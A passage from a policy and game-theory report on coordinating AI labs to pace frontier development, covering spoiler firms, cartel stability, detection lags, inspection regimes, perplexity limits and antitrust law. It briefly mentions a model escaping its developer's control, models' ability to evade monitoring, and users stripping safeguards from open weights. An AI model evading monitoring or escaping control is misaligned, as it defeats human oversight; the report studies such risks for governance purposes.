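A lab that wrongly trusts a rival may lose only a little. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down for a rival that never does gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The loss is about 1.5%, so a lab that counted even a little of the harm to the public might slow down anyway.

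Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. With g at 0.7 and a constant hazard, the lower cutoff falls to 0.03. Patience also helps if the hazard grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. A lab that free models have brought close to bankruptcy can't be patient, so a spoiler could plausibly weaken an understanding between two other labs without developing anything dangerous itself.

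### Adding a spoiler

Now suppose that a third firm earns most of its money from something other than models. This extension is original to this report. A disaster would destroy only a share s of the third firm's expected future earnings, while the two labs would still lose everything. If its earnings grow with progress as fast as the labs' do, it prefers joint pacing to joint racing only if

s × effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

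With s = 0.1, the third firm wants to pace only once the hazard reaches 0.6, ten times the labs' threshold. At a hazard of 0.10, the labs would gain from pacing but the third firm would rather race. If s is zero, the third firm would not want to pace at any hazard.

Fear of retaliation can disappear as an incentive, just as fear of disaster can. In this model, fear of retaliation works through β, which may be zero or even negative for a company that sells chips or cloud computing. That is why threats failed against the chip maker in the previous section.

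A firm can lose one of the two incentives and keep the other. Suppose AI agents do so much damage that governments shut down the AI industry. Meta would still have its advertising business and Amazon its retail business, so s would be fairly small for both. Nvidia, however, would lose much of its market. A chip maker may therefore have little to fear from retaliation but a great deal to fear from a disaster, so it could be a more willing partner than one would expect from its spoiler incentives. If the disaster wrecked the whole economy, s would be close to 1 for every firm.

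### Does it matter if the spoiler is behind?

The hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the most capable firm, so a release by a follower adds no risk. The two labs could ignore a spoiler that was far behind, but not for long. Suppose it starts half a unit behind and advances at the full speed of one unit a year, while the labs advance at 0.4. It gains 0.6 units a year on them and draws level in ten months. From then on the spoiler determines the hazard, and the labs give up profit without reducing the danger. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a follower that learns by copying the leaders' models would slow down when they did.

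Looking only at the most capable model makes sense if the main danger is that this model escapes its developer's control. It is wrong for misuse, because that danger also depends on who can use a model and whether its safeguards stay on. GLM-5.3, for example, was less capable than the best closed models, but anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. Looking only at the most capable model is also wrong if the trailing lab is careless enough to cause an accident with a weaker one. Gan's racing model allows for this by giving each lab its own hazard.

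A rough correction, also original to this report, is to count publishing the weights as extra capability. Suppose an open-weight model is as dangerous as a closed model 0.8 units more capable. If the labs are at the safety threshold and the spoiler is half a unit behind them, its release counts as 0.3 units above the threshold, and the two labs could not prevent this even by pacing perfectly. Nobody can recall the weights, so the danger lasts until the threshold has risen by 0.3 units, which takes nine months at 0.4 units a year.

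### The advantage of staying outside

Even a firm that wants everyone to hold back may prefer not to join them. Economists know this problem from cartels. When the members of a cartel cut production, the price rises, and a firm outside the cartel can sell as much as it likes at the higher price. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and Weymark (1983), in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*, defined a stable cartel as one that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. If k firms are members, the conditions are

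member's profit with k members ≥ outsider's profit with k − 1 members

outsider's profit with k members ≥ member's profit with k + 1 members

The same conditions apply to an agreement on safety. In this invented example with five labs, each lab that holds back loses 5 but reduces the danger, and that reduction is worth 2 to every lab, whether or not it has joined the agreement.

| Labs holding back | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
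|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

The five labs' combined payoff is highest if they all hold back. But a lab that leaves the full agreement gets a payoff of 8 instead of 5. A lab that leaves always gains 5 and loses only 2, so no agreement of any size is stable.

One remedy is for the agreement to take effect only once enough labs have joined. Suppose the minimum is three and exactly three join. If one leaves, the agreement lapses and that lab gets 0 instead of 1, so it stays. An outsider gets 6 and would get only 3 by joining, so it stays out. But outsiders get six times as much as members, so every lab has a reason to wait for three others to sign.

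Requiring all five labs to sign removes that reason, because there are no outsiders, but it also gives a spoiler a veto. If four signatures are enough, the other labs can go ahead and get 3 each, provided the spoiler does nothing beyond refusing to sign. If it also publishes a free model that reduces each member's payoff by 2, they get 1 each. If the reduction is 4, they lose by taking part and won't sign. So whether the willing labs can hold back without the spoiler depends on how much it can damage their sales.

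A high minimum also works only if labs believe the agreement will lapse when membership falls below it. Suppose the minimum is four, four labs have joined and one leaves. The other three are supposed to stop holding back, but they would then get nothing, whereas they get 1 each if they carry on. A lab that expects them to carry on will leave, because it then gets 6 instead of 3. With a minimum of three, the threat to stop is believable, because if one of three members left, the other two would get −1 each by carrying on. With a higher minimum, the agreement would therefore have to lapse automatically, without giving the remaining labs a chance to reconsider.

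### What makes cooperation likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. The table applies each factor to the earlier trust dilemma, in which a lab scores 3 if both labs hold back, 2 if it releases alone, 1 if both release and 0 if it holds back alone. The numbers and the table's last column are this report's own.

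| Factor | Example in the trust dilemma | What a spoiler changes |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A lab is more confident that the other will hold back | The labs may be confident that the spoiler won't |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint pays 4 instead of 3 | The spoiler gets little of the benefit |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone pays 0.5 instead of 0 | A free substitute takes customers from the lab that holds back |
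| Low advantage | Releasing alone pays 1 instead of 2 | The spoiler gains from the labs' losses |
| Shared downside | Both releasing pays 0.5 instead of 1 | The spoiler has few model profits to lose |

With any one of the four changes in payoffs, a lab should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other lab will too. Without them, the chance has to be more than one half. Trust affects the lab's estimate of that chance, but goodwill won't change the estimate much if the other lab plainly gains from breaking ranks, so an agreement with a spoiler has to change the spoiler's payoffs.

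If an agreement takes effect only once a minimum number of labs have joined, each lab is less exposed to rivals that don't hold back, because none has to hold back until enough others have promised to. Askell and colleagues also recommend joint research on shared problems and more outside oversight. These would help labs that already want to cooperate.

As a worst case, they assume that companies care only about profit, and they warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling. The warning applies to spoilers too. A cloud company's managers may not want to publish something dangerous, however much it would help sales.

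### Paying the spoiler to stop

Labs could pay a company not to release a free model. In this report's earlier example, a cloud company gained $1 by releasing one, which cost a lab $12 in profit. If the lab had paid the company $3 not to release it, the company would have been $2 better off and the lab $9 better off than with the release.

A lab that pays one company encourages others to make the same threat. The deal is also bad for customers, who got five jobs for $30 with the free model and would go back to three. A government that supports open models for strategic reasons may not want money.

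Shared ownership would be simpler, because the spoiler would automatically share the lab's losses. A stake of one twelfth, about 8.3%, would cancel the cloud company's $1 gain. Amazon and Google already hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion each. But a free model takes customers from several labs at once, and a company that owns part of one lab may still be willing to hurt the others.

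*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes sharing profits on a much larger scale. AI companies would promise in advance to donate a share of their profits if those profits ever became so large that only a transformative advance in AI could explain them. This would make winning the race worth less, which in Gan's model gives labs less reason to hurry.

The proposal would do little to stop a spoiler. It was meant to benefit the public, so the labs would have to rewrite it to compensate a particular company. Even then, a 5% chance of receiving $10 many years from now is worth less than $1 of profit today. A good enough free model could also keep margins too low for any lab to earn a windfall.

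### Bringing chip and cloud companies inside

Companies that sell computing power have some of the strongest incentives to give models away, and other would-be spoilers need the computing power they sell. If these companies joined an agreement, they could refuse to supply anyone training a model beyond the agreed limit.

A shortage of computing could delay a spoiler by years. In the earlier example, a spoiler half a unit behind labs advancing at 0.4 units a year caught up in ten months at its full speed of 1 unit a year. If a shortage cut its speed to 0.5, it would gain only 0.1 units a year on the labs and would need five years to catch up.

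However, Amazon and Google own huge data centres, so a refusal by other suppliers would not stop them quickly. A Chinese lab could turn to Chinese chips. The suppliers would also have to turn away customers. They might accept a slowdown in training if labs used the spare computers to serve their own users, because the suppliers would still get paid. They would be much less willing if the labs cancelled their orders.

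### Pacing the Frontier

Neither of the two main public attempts at cooperation in 2026 stops a firm from breaking ranks. The first was Pacing the Frontier, a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't promise to slow down or ask anyone else to yet.

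More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the next day. Fortune (2026) named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, among them. Fudenberg and Koh put the total at 1,386 by mid-September. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

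Support for the letter was uneven. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of its employees on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). xAI was notably absent. This pattern fits the idea that firms with the most to lose from a race are keenest to slow it, since Anthropic and OpenAI depend on models far more than Google does. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, which could explain its lead just as well. Communicate's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists Microsoft and Mistral, a French lab that publishes open models, among the signers' employers. It doesn't mention Nvidia, Amazon or any Chinese lab.

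Four days earlier, Nvidia and Amazon had signed a different letter, an industry letter in favour of open weights published by Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that 235 companies had signed it. OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic didn't. A company can consistently support both letters if it thinks that only the most advanced models are dangerous enough to justify slowing down. That position gets harder to defend if followers keep releasing weights while the leaders pause, because the followers' models eventually become the most advanced.

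### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The second attempt included some likely spoilers. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

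The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in hacking, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. The companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

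None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops models or stops it from giving them away. Meta or Nvidia could publish a model purely to hurt a competitor and still keep every promise, as long as it ran the checks. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese labs didn't sign, but even if Amazon had, it could still have released Ergo two months later.

The accord may be more useful for what it could lead to. Outside auditors would give each lab some reason to believe what the others say about their safeguards. The regular meetings also include Nvidia. But antitrust lawyers worry about meetings where competitors discuss how to develop their products.

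### Is an agreement legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a major US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they generally treat agreements to limit output as illegal, whatever the reason. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into that category, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

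Even a court willing to weigh an agreement's benefits might not count safety as one. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but a lab that lost the case could have to pay triple damages.

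The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Labs that each decide for themselves face little risk, because they have no agreement. A formal contract between them carries the most risk. Felstead considers it more defensible for each lab to sign separately with the same auditor, which would test models and trigger the pauses, although one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause effective, but they are also good evidence that the labs have an agreement.

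The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe would be among the safest kinds legally, because each firm can watch its rival and respond without an agreement. But even the suspicion of an agreement can lead to a lawsuit. In September, after several AI leaders had spoken in favour of pacing, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust case. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this may have harmed paying subscribers.

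Official US guidance on collaboration between competitors is thin. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and began asking for views on new ones only in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. Just Security reports that employees of leading labs often blame their companies' lawyers, who worry about antitrust, for the lack of cooperation on security.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.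 In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that the companies may not need a waiver for much of their safety work, because existing law already leaves them more room than the debate suggests.

The critics' suspicion is most reasonable for the remedies aimed at spoilers. If labs paid a company not to release a cheap model, or persuaded chip makers to cut it off, customers would lose their best alternative to the labs' own products, which is also what an ordinary cartel would want. An agreement that left the spoiler free to compete should be easier to defend in court, since customers could still buy from the spoiler, but the spoiler could also undo the agreement more easily.

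## What would verification have to detect, and how quickly?

An agreement to hold back won't last if a member can break it without the others finding out. How easily they can find out depends on what the members have promised.

A promise not to train beyond some limit is the hardest to check, because training happens inside a data centre and leaves outsiders nothing to examine. But a lab that breaks this promise can still stop the training run or delete the model. A promise not to deploy a capability is easier to check when the lab breaks it by selling the capability, since anyone can buy access and test it. But a lab can also use the capability in its own research, which outsiders won't see.

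A promise not to publish weights is the easiest to check, because everyone learns of a breach almost at once. But nobody can reverse a release, so checks are useful mainly before it happens.

### How long a breach can go unnoticed

The detection lag is the time between a firm breaking an agreement and the other parties finding out. Suppose that cheating earns a firm an extra G a month until the others find out. The agreement then collapses for good, which costs the firm C a month, the value of the agreement to it. If r is its monthly discount rate and τ is the detection lag in months, then in today's money

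gain from cheating = G × (1 − e^(−rτ)) / r

loss once the others find out = C × e^(−rτ) / r

The firm keeps its promise if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Rearranging gives the longest detection lag that still deters it:

τ = ln(1 + C/G) / r

If the agreement is worth a tenth of the gain from cheating (C/G = 0.1) and the discount rate is 3% a month, the other parties have about 3.2 months to detect cheating. If the agreement is worth as much as the gain from cheating, they have 23 months. A firm short of cash cares less about the future, and doubling its discount rate to 6% halves the 3.2 months to 1.6. A price war can therefore make an agreement harder to verify even if the inspectors are just as good.

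For a spoiler, C may be close to zero, because such a lab has little profit from models for the agreement to protect and may earn more when the other labs race. If so, the longest tolerable lag is zero, and detection alone can't deter the spoiler. This application to spoilers is original to this report.

A penalty would give the others more time to notice. If the firm also had to pay a fine worth ten months of its gains when they found out, they would have 8.7 months, even with C at zero. But someone would need the legal power to impose the fine, and the labs don't have it.

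The formula assumes that the firm stops gaining once the others find out, but a firm that publishes weights keeps gaining. Customers keep using the free model, and the spoiler keeps selling them computing. If the gain never faded, a firm with C at zero would publish unless the fine was worth at least 33 months of gains (1 divided by 3%), even if everyone noticed immediately. The fine could be smaller if the gain faded as better models came out, but it would usually still have to be much larger than for a breach that others can stop.

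### Models that stay inside the lab

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of two cautious firms to the case where each can hide its latest progress. A firm's rival sees a new AI model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing can therefore continue for the whole lag while its rival still thinks both are holding back. By the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead it never has to give up.

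The longest lag the two firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous racing is. This report applies the formula to the earlier figures, in which safety research advances at 0.4 units a year and a racing firm at 1, and assumes a constant hazard.

| Hazard while racing | Longest lag that still allows both firms to hold back |
|---|---|
| Below 6% a year | None |
| 7% | 8.6 months |
| 10% | 3.3 years |
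| 15% or more | Any |

These lags can be this long because the cheating firm would lose everything in a disaster. The spoiler in the earlier extension would lose only a tenth of its earnings, so at a 10% hazard it would race even if its rival could see everything.

Real labs keep models private for months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that in December Anthropic disclosed three unreleased internal models, dating from August, September and November. The oldest had been private for about four months. Four months would be short enough for two firms facing a 7% hazard, although nobody knows the real hazard.

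Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI risk research group METR, work inside the lab and track its unreleased models. A firm could gain from accepting this, because its rival would have less reason to fear that it has a secret lead. The case for an evaluator is probably stronger than their analysis implies, because they assume that a model creates no danger until the firm deploys it. The model that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026 was still a research model.

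### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) asks how much monitoring an agreement would need between a country that leads in AI and one that is six months behind. Both agree to pause capability research and continue safety research, but either could secretly break the pause.

In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. If one country cheats and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own research and the cheater gets 1. Cheating is therefore worse on average than keeping the agreement if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. That threshold is surprisingly low, since a cheater would still succeed 68% of the time.

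To count, the discovery has to come before the follower catches up with the paused leader. Gan assumes that inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If the follower needs w months to catch up, the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw), and reaching 32% requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring also costs money. Each country pays 27m for a monitoring level of m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more to it than a race, so neither will accept a level above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if monitoring at or below that level is enough to deter cheating.

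At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. At first, it makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, but it has less left to learn as it gets closer. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a programme that starts later can use more computers and catch up sooner, even though neither country's models have improved.

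| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Least monitoring that deters cheating | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window closes when catching up takes less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. A fixed standard for inspectors can therefore become too weak as the pause goes on. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough at the start, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before the inspectors found it.

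How long the agreement can last is sensitive to almost every assumption. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. The limit falls to 10.9 months if either the leader needs two months to restart its research after a discovery or computing doubles every three months instead of six. A follower six months behind with as much computing as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and let inspectors check it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the limit rises to 25.5 months.

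Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so the month 18.9 figure shouldn't be used to plan a treaty. The general argument is more robust, but it depends on the leader being willing to restart its research if the other side cheats. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the other side cheat than race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

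Gan's model covers governments that both prefer a joint pause to a race. A spoiler that does just as well in a race would pay nothing for monitoring, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. A spoiler could also ruin an agreement between two other parties. If a company outside the agreement publishes a model as good as the paused leader's, the follower catches up at once without breaking any promise. Both inferences are this report's, not Gan's.

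### What the tools would catch

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the proposal that Gan set out to test, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited centres, and research would be open to view. Gan notes that inspection helped nuclear arms control but leaves open how well it would work for AI.

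Computing records are the obvious starting point, because training a leading model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. But a limit on the computing used in each training run can miss important models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10^26 operations. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than that to train, in many cases far less. They included models that advanced the frontier. Lowering the threshold would catch more models, but it would have to keep falling as training methods improved.

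Chips themselves could also record how much work they had done and which other chips they were connected to, which would make it harder to hide a large training run in an undeclared data centre. This wouldn't cover chips already sold without the feature, or chips from a manufacturer that refused to add it. It would also be hard to tell training from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time answering questions, just as it does when it serves customers.

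Outside evaluation before release suits a promise not to publish dangerous weights, because an evaluator can test the finished model while the firm can still withhold it. The evaluator has to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and should therefore remove them before testing. Z.ai's two-week evaluation of GLM-5.3 with security partners shows that a company can delay releasing its weights for testing. Z.ai published them anyway, so testing protects people only if somebody can act on a bad result. An evaluator also sees only what the firm hands over and would miss a stronger model kept for internal use.

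An auditor with access to a lab's code and training data can find more, but may also learn secrets that would help a competitor, so labs have reason to resist. Some access already exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, refers to an unredacted METR report on Anthropic that the public can't read. The auditors that the White House accord promised could get similar access, but the accord set no limit on development for them to enforce.

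Whistleblowers can reveal what a firm hides from its auditors. But they have to know that a project breaks the rules and be willing to risk their careers. Far fewer people signed Pacing the Frontier at Google than at Anthropic, which suggests that whistleblowers may be scarcest where they would be most useful. Employees at a company that hires people who believe in open weights are even less likely to report an upcoming release.

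Most of these tools are poor at catching distillation (training on a better model's answers). The copier need not repeat the research that produced those answers, so it may use too little computing to attract an inspector's attention. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research amounts to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing, yet the follower stays only six months behind. Gan counts all learning from the leader, not just copied answers. Halving the rate of that learning would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

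The copied lab may notice a customer who asks millions of unusual questions, but a careful copier can spread them across many accounts. An auditor who reads the training data has a better chance of detecting the copying if the copier has joined the agreement and hands over the real data. Copying alone probably won't take a follower past a paused leader, but a spoiler only needs a model good enough to take the leader's customers. Copying can provide one without a large training run that inspectors could detect.

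### A speed limit based on perplexity

If computing is a poor measure of progress, labs could try to limit models' abilities more directly. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one way to do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which recommended comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

For each token in the text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

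loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A better model gives the right token a higher probability, so its loss is lower.

Pachocki proposed that labs agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs wouldn't cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage predicting new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made the broader case for limiting how far AI gets ahead of people.

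A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. If a lab finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the model's perplexity still shows how good it is. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though this helped competitors.

But the measure is easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln(0) is infinite, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would spot that, but a lab could worsen the score less obviously through its choice of training data. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train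 the model a little further to bring out abilities the lab had hidden.

Even honest labs would have trouble comparing their scores, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total −ln(p) of 105. One lab splits the passage into 150 tokens and reports a loss of 0.70 per token. The other splits it into 130 and reports 0.81. If the limit is 0.70, the first lab has to stop and the second can continue. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, and Larsen and colleagues expect a third party could easily create a shared test.

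A deeper problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), made this objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

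The table uses Anthropic's scores for overall capability, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Mowshowitz noticed the same problem over a longer period. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those two releases.

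Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that pattern held under a limit, the limit could cut the pace of progress by roughly half at most. It might slow progress less than that, because labs would put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

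Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to give a model aims its developers didn't intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger, but labs can dispute them more easily than a single number.

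Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think auditors would catch the worst cheating and could improve the standard over time. They worry more that labs would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A lab that later broke the agreement could adopt several of them at once. Gan's clock would then run faster than growth in computing alone implies, because a secret programme would start with better methods as well as more computers.

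A breach also takes longer to detect when the limit's boundaries are disputed. In this section's first example, the other labs had 3.2 months to discover a breach. If the auditors need one month to notice an odd perplexity score and the lab can spend three more arguing that it had a good reason to change its tokens, detection takes four months and the lab gains by cheating.

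## Can law change the spoiler's payoff without protecting incumbents?

A government can impose the fines that labs can't impose on each other, and it can stop a firm from publishing a dangerous model in the first place. It can also use the same powers to shelter established labs from a cheaper competitor. Which of these a law does depends largely on the part of the spoiler's payoff it changes. The formula for that payoff was

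Payoff = R + C + P + X − K − H

The cloud company in the earlier example made a net gain of $80 million by publishing a free model, and $200 million of its return was X, the benefit of weakening a competitor. A law that removed X would stop the release, but it would protect the competitor even if the free model were harmless. A law that raises K (the cost of making and releasing the model) or H (the harm the company counts as its own loss) can apply only to dangerous models.

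### Testing and liability

Suppose a compulsory safety test before release adds $5 million to K for the cloud company. If the model passes, the company publishes it and still gains $75 million. If the model fails and a regulator blocks it, the company has wasted most of the $500 million it spent. That risk gives the company a good reason to leave dangerous abilities out of its model, but no reason to charge more for it.

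Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a rule of this kind. Outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a release only because of those risks.

Liability for foreseeable harm raises H. Suppose the free model's expected harm is $1 billion and the company counts only $20 million of it. If courts made the company pay for a tenth of the harm, H would rise to $100 million and cancel the gain. Nobody would have to decide in advance which models were dangerous, and the publisher of a harmless one would owe nothing.

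The difficulty is proving who caused the harm. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank seeking compensation might have to show that another model wouldn't have worked just as well, and then collect from a Chinese company.

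### Laws against low prices

Predatory-pricing law acts on X. Since Brooke Group, a 1993 Supreme Court case, American courts have required plaintiffs to show that the price was below cost and that the seller had a realistic prospect of earning back its losses. An extra download costs the developer almost nothing, so even a price of zero may not count as below cost. A spoiler that profits from a complement also doesn't need to raise its prices later to recover its losses.

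The committee presents some evidence of a plan to charge later. It found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, though anyone with an older model can normally keep using it on the old terms. It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy on combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", but that describes making customers dependent, which many companies try to do.

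Anti-dumping law fits even less well. Dumping usually means selling a good abroad for less than it costs at home, and governments respond with a duty at the border. Downloadable weights are free in both countries and don't pass through customs. Duties on subsidised imports would also need something to tax, but they would suit the facts better, since the committee reports that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

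A government could instead tax American hosts that run Chinese models. Their customers would pay more whether the model was good at hacking or only at translation, and closed labs would gain in either case. Of the tools considered here, this tax is the one most fairly criticized as protecting incumbents.

### Chips and copied answers

Export controls on chips raise K for foreign developers and hold down the quality of their models. Even a small difference in quality could matter, because in the payoff model a lab that withheld a dangerous capability could cover its costs against a free model of quality 7 but not against one of quality 8.

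But a lab that is short of chips, like Moonshot, also loses fewer sales by giving its model away, so chip controls could make Chinese models both worse and more open.

The controls also failed to keep restricted chips from Moonshot, if Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is right about Kimi K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his allegation that Moonshot bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more of them in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims. Kratsios's account would help both supporters and opponents of the controls, because it would mean that the chips were worth smuggling and that the ban didn't stop Moonshot from getting them.

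Limits on copying closed models raise K too, because the copier has to do more of its own research. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The two sides of the open-weights dispute are closest on limiting this kind of copying. The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying. A ban on all distillation would also hurt startups that use it legitimately.

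A lab can make copying harder without help from a foreign court, because the copier has to use the lab's service. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. As of mid-October, the federal government had no comprehensive policy on distillation.

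### A penalty for staying closed

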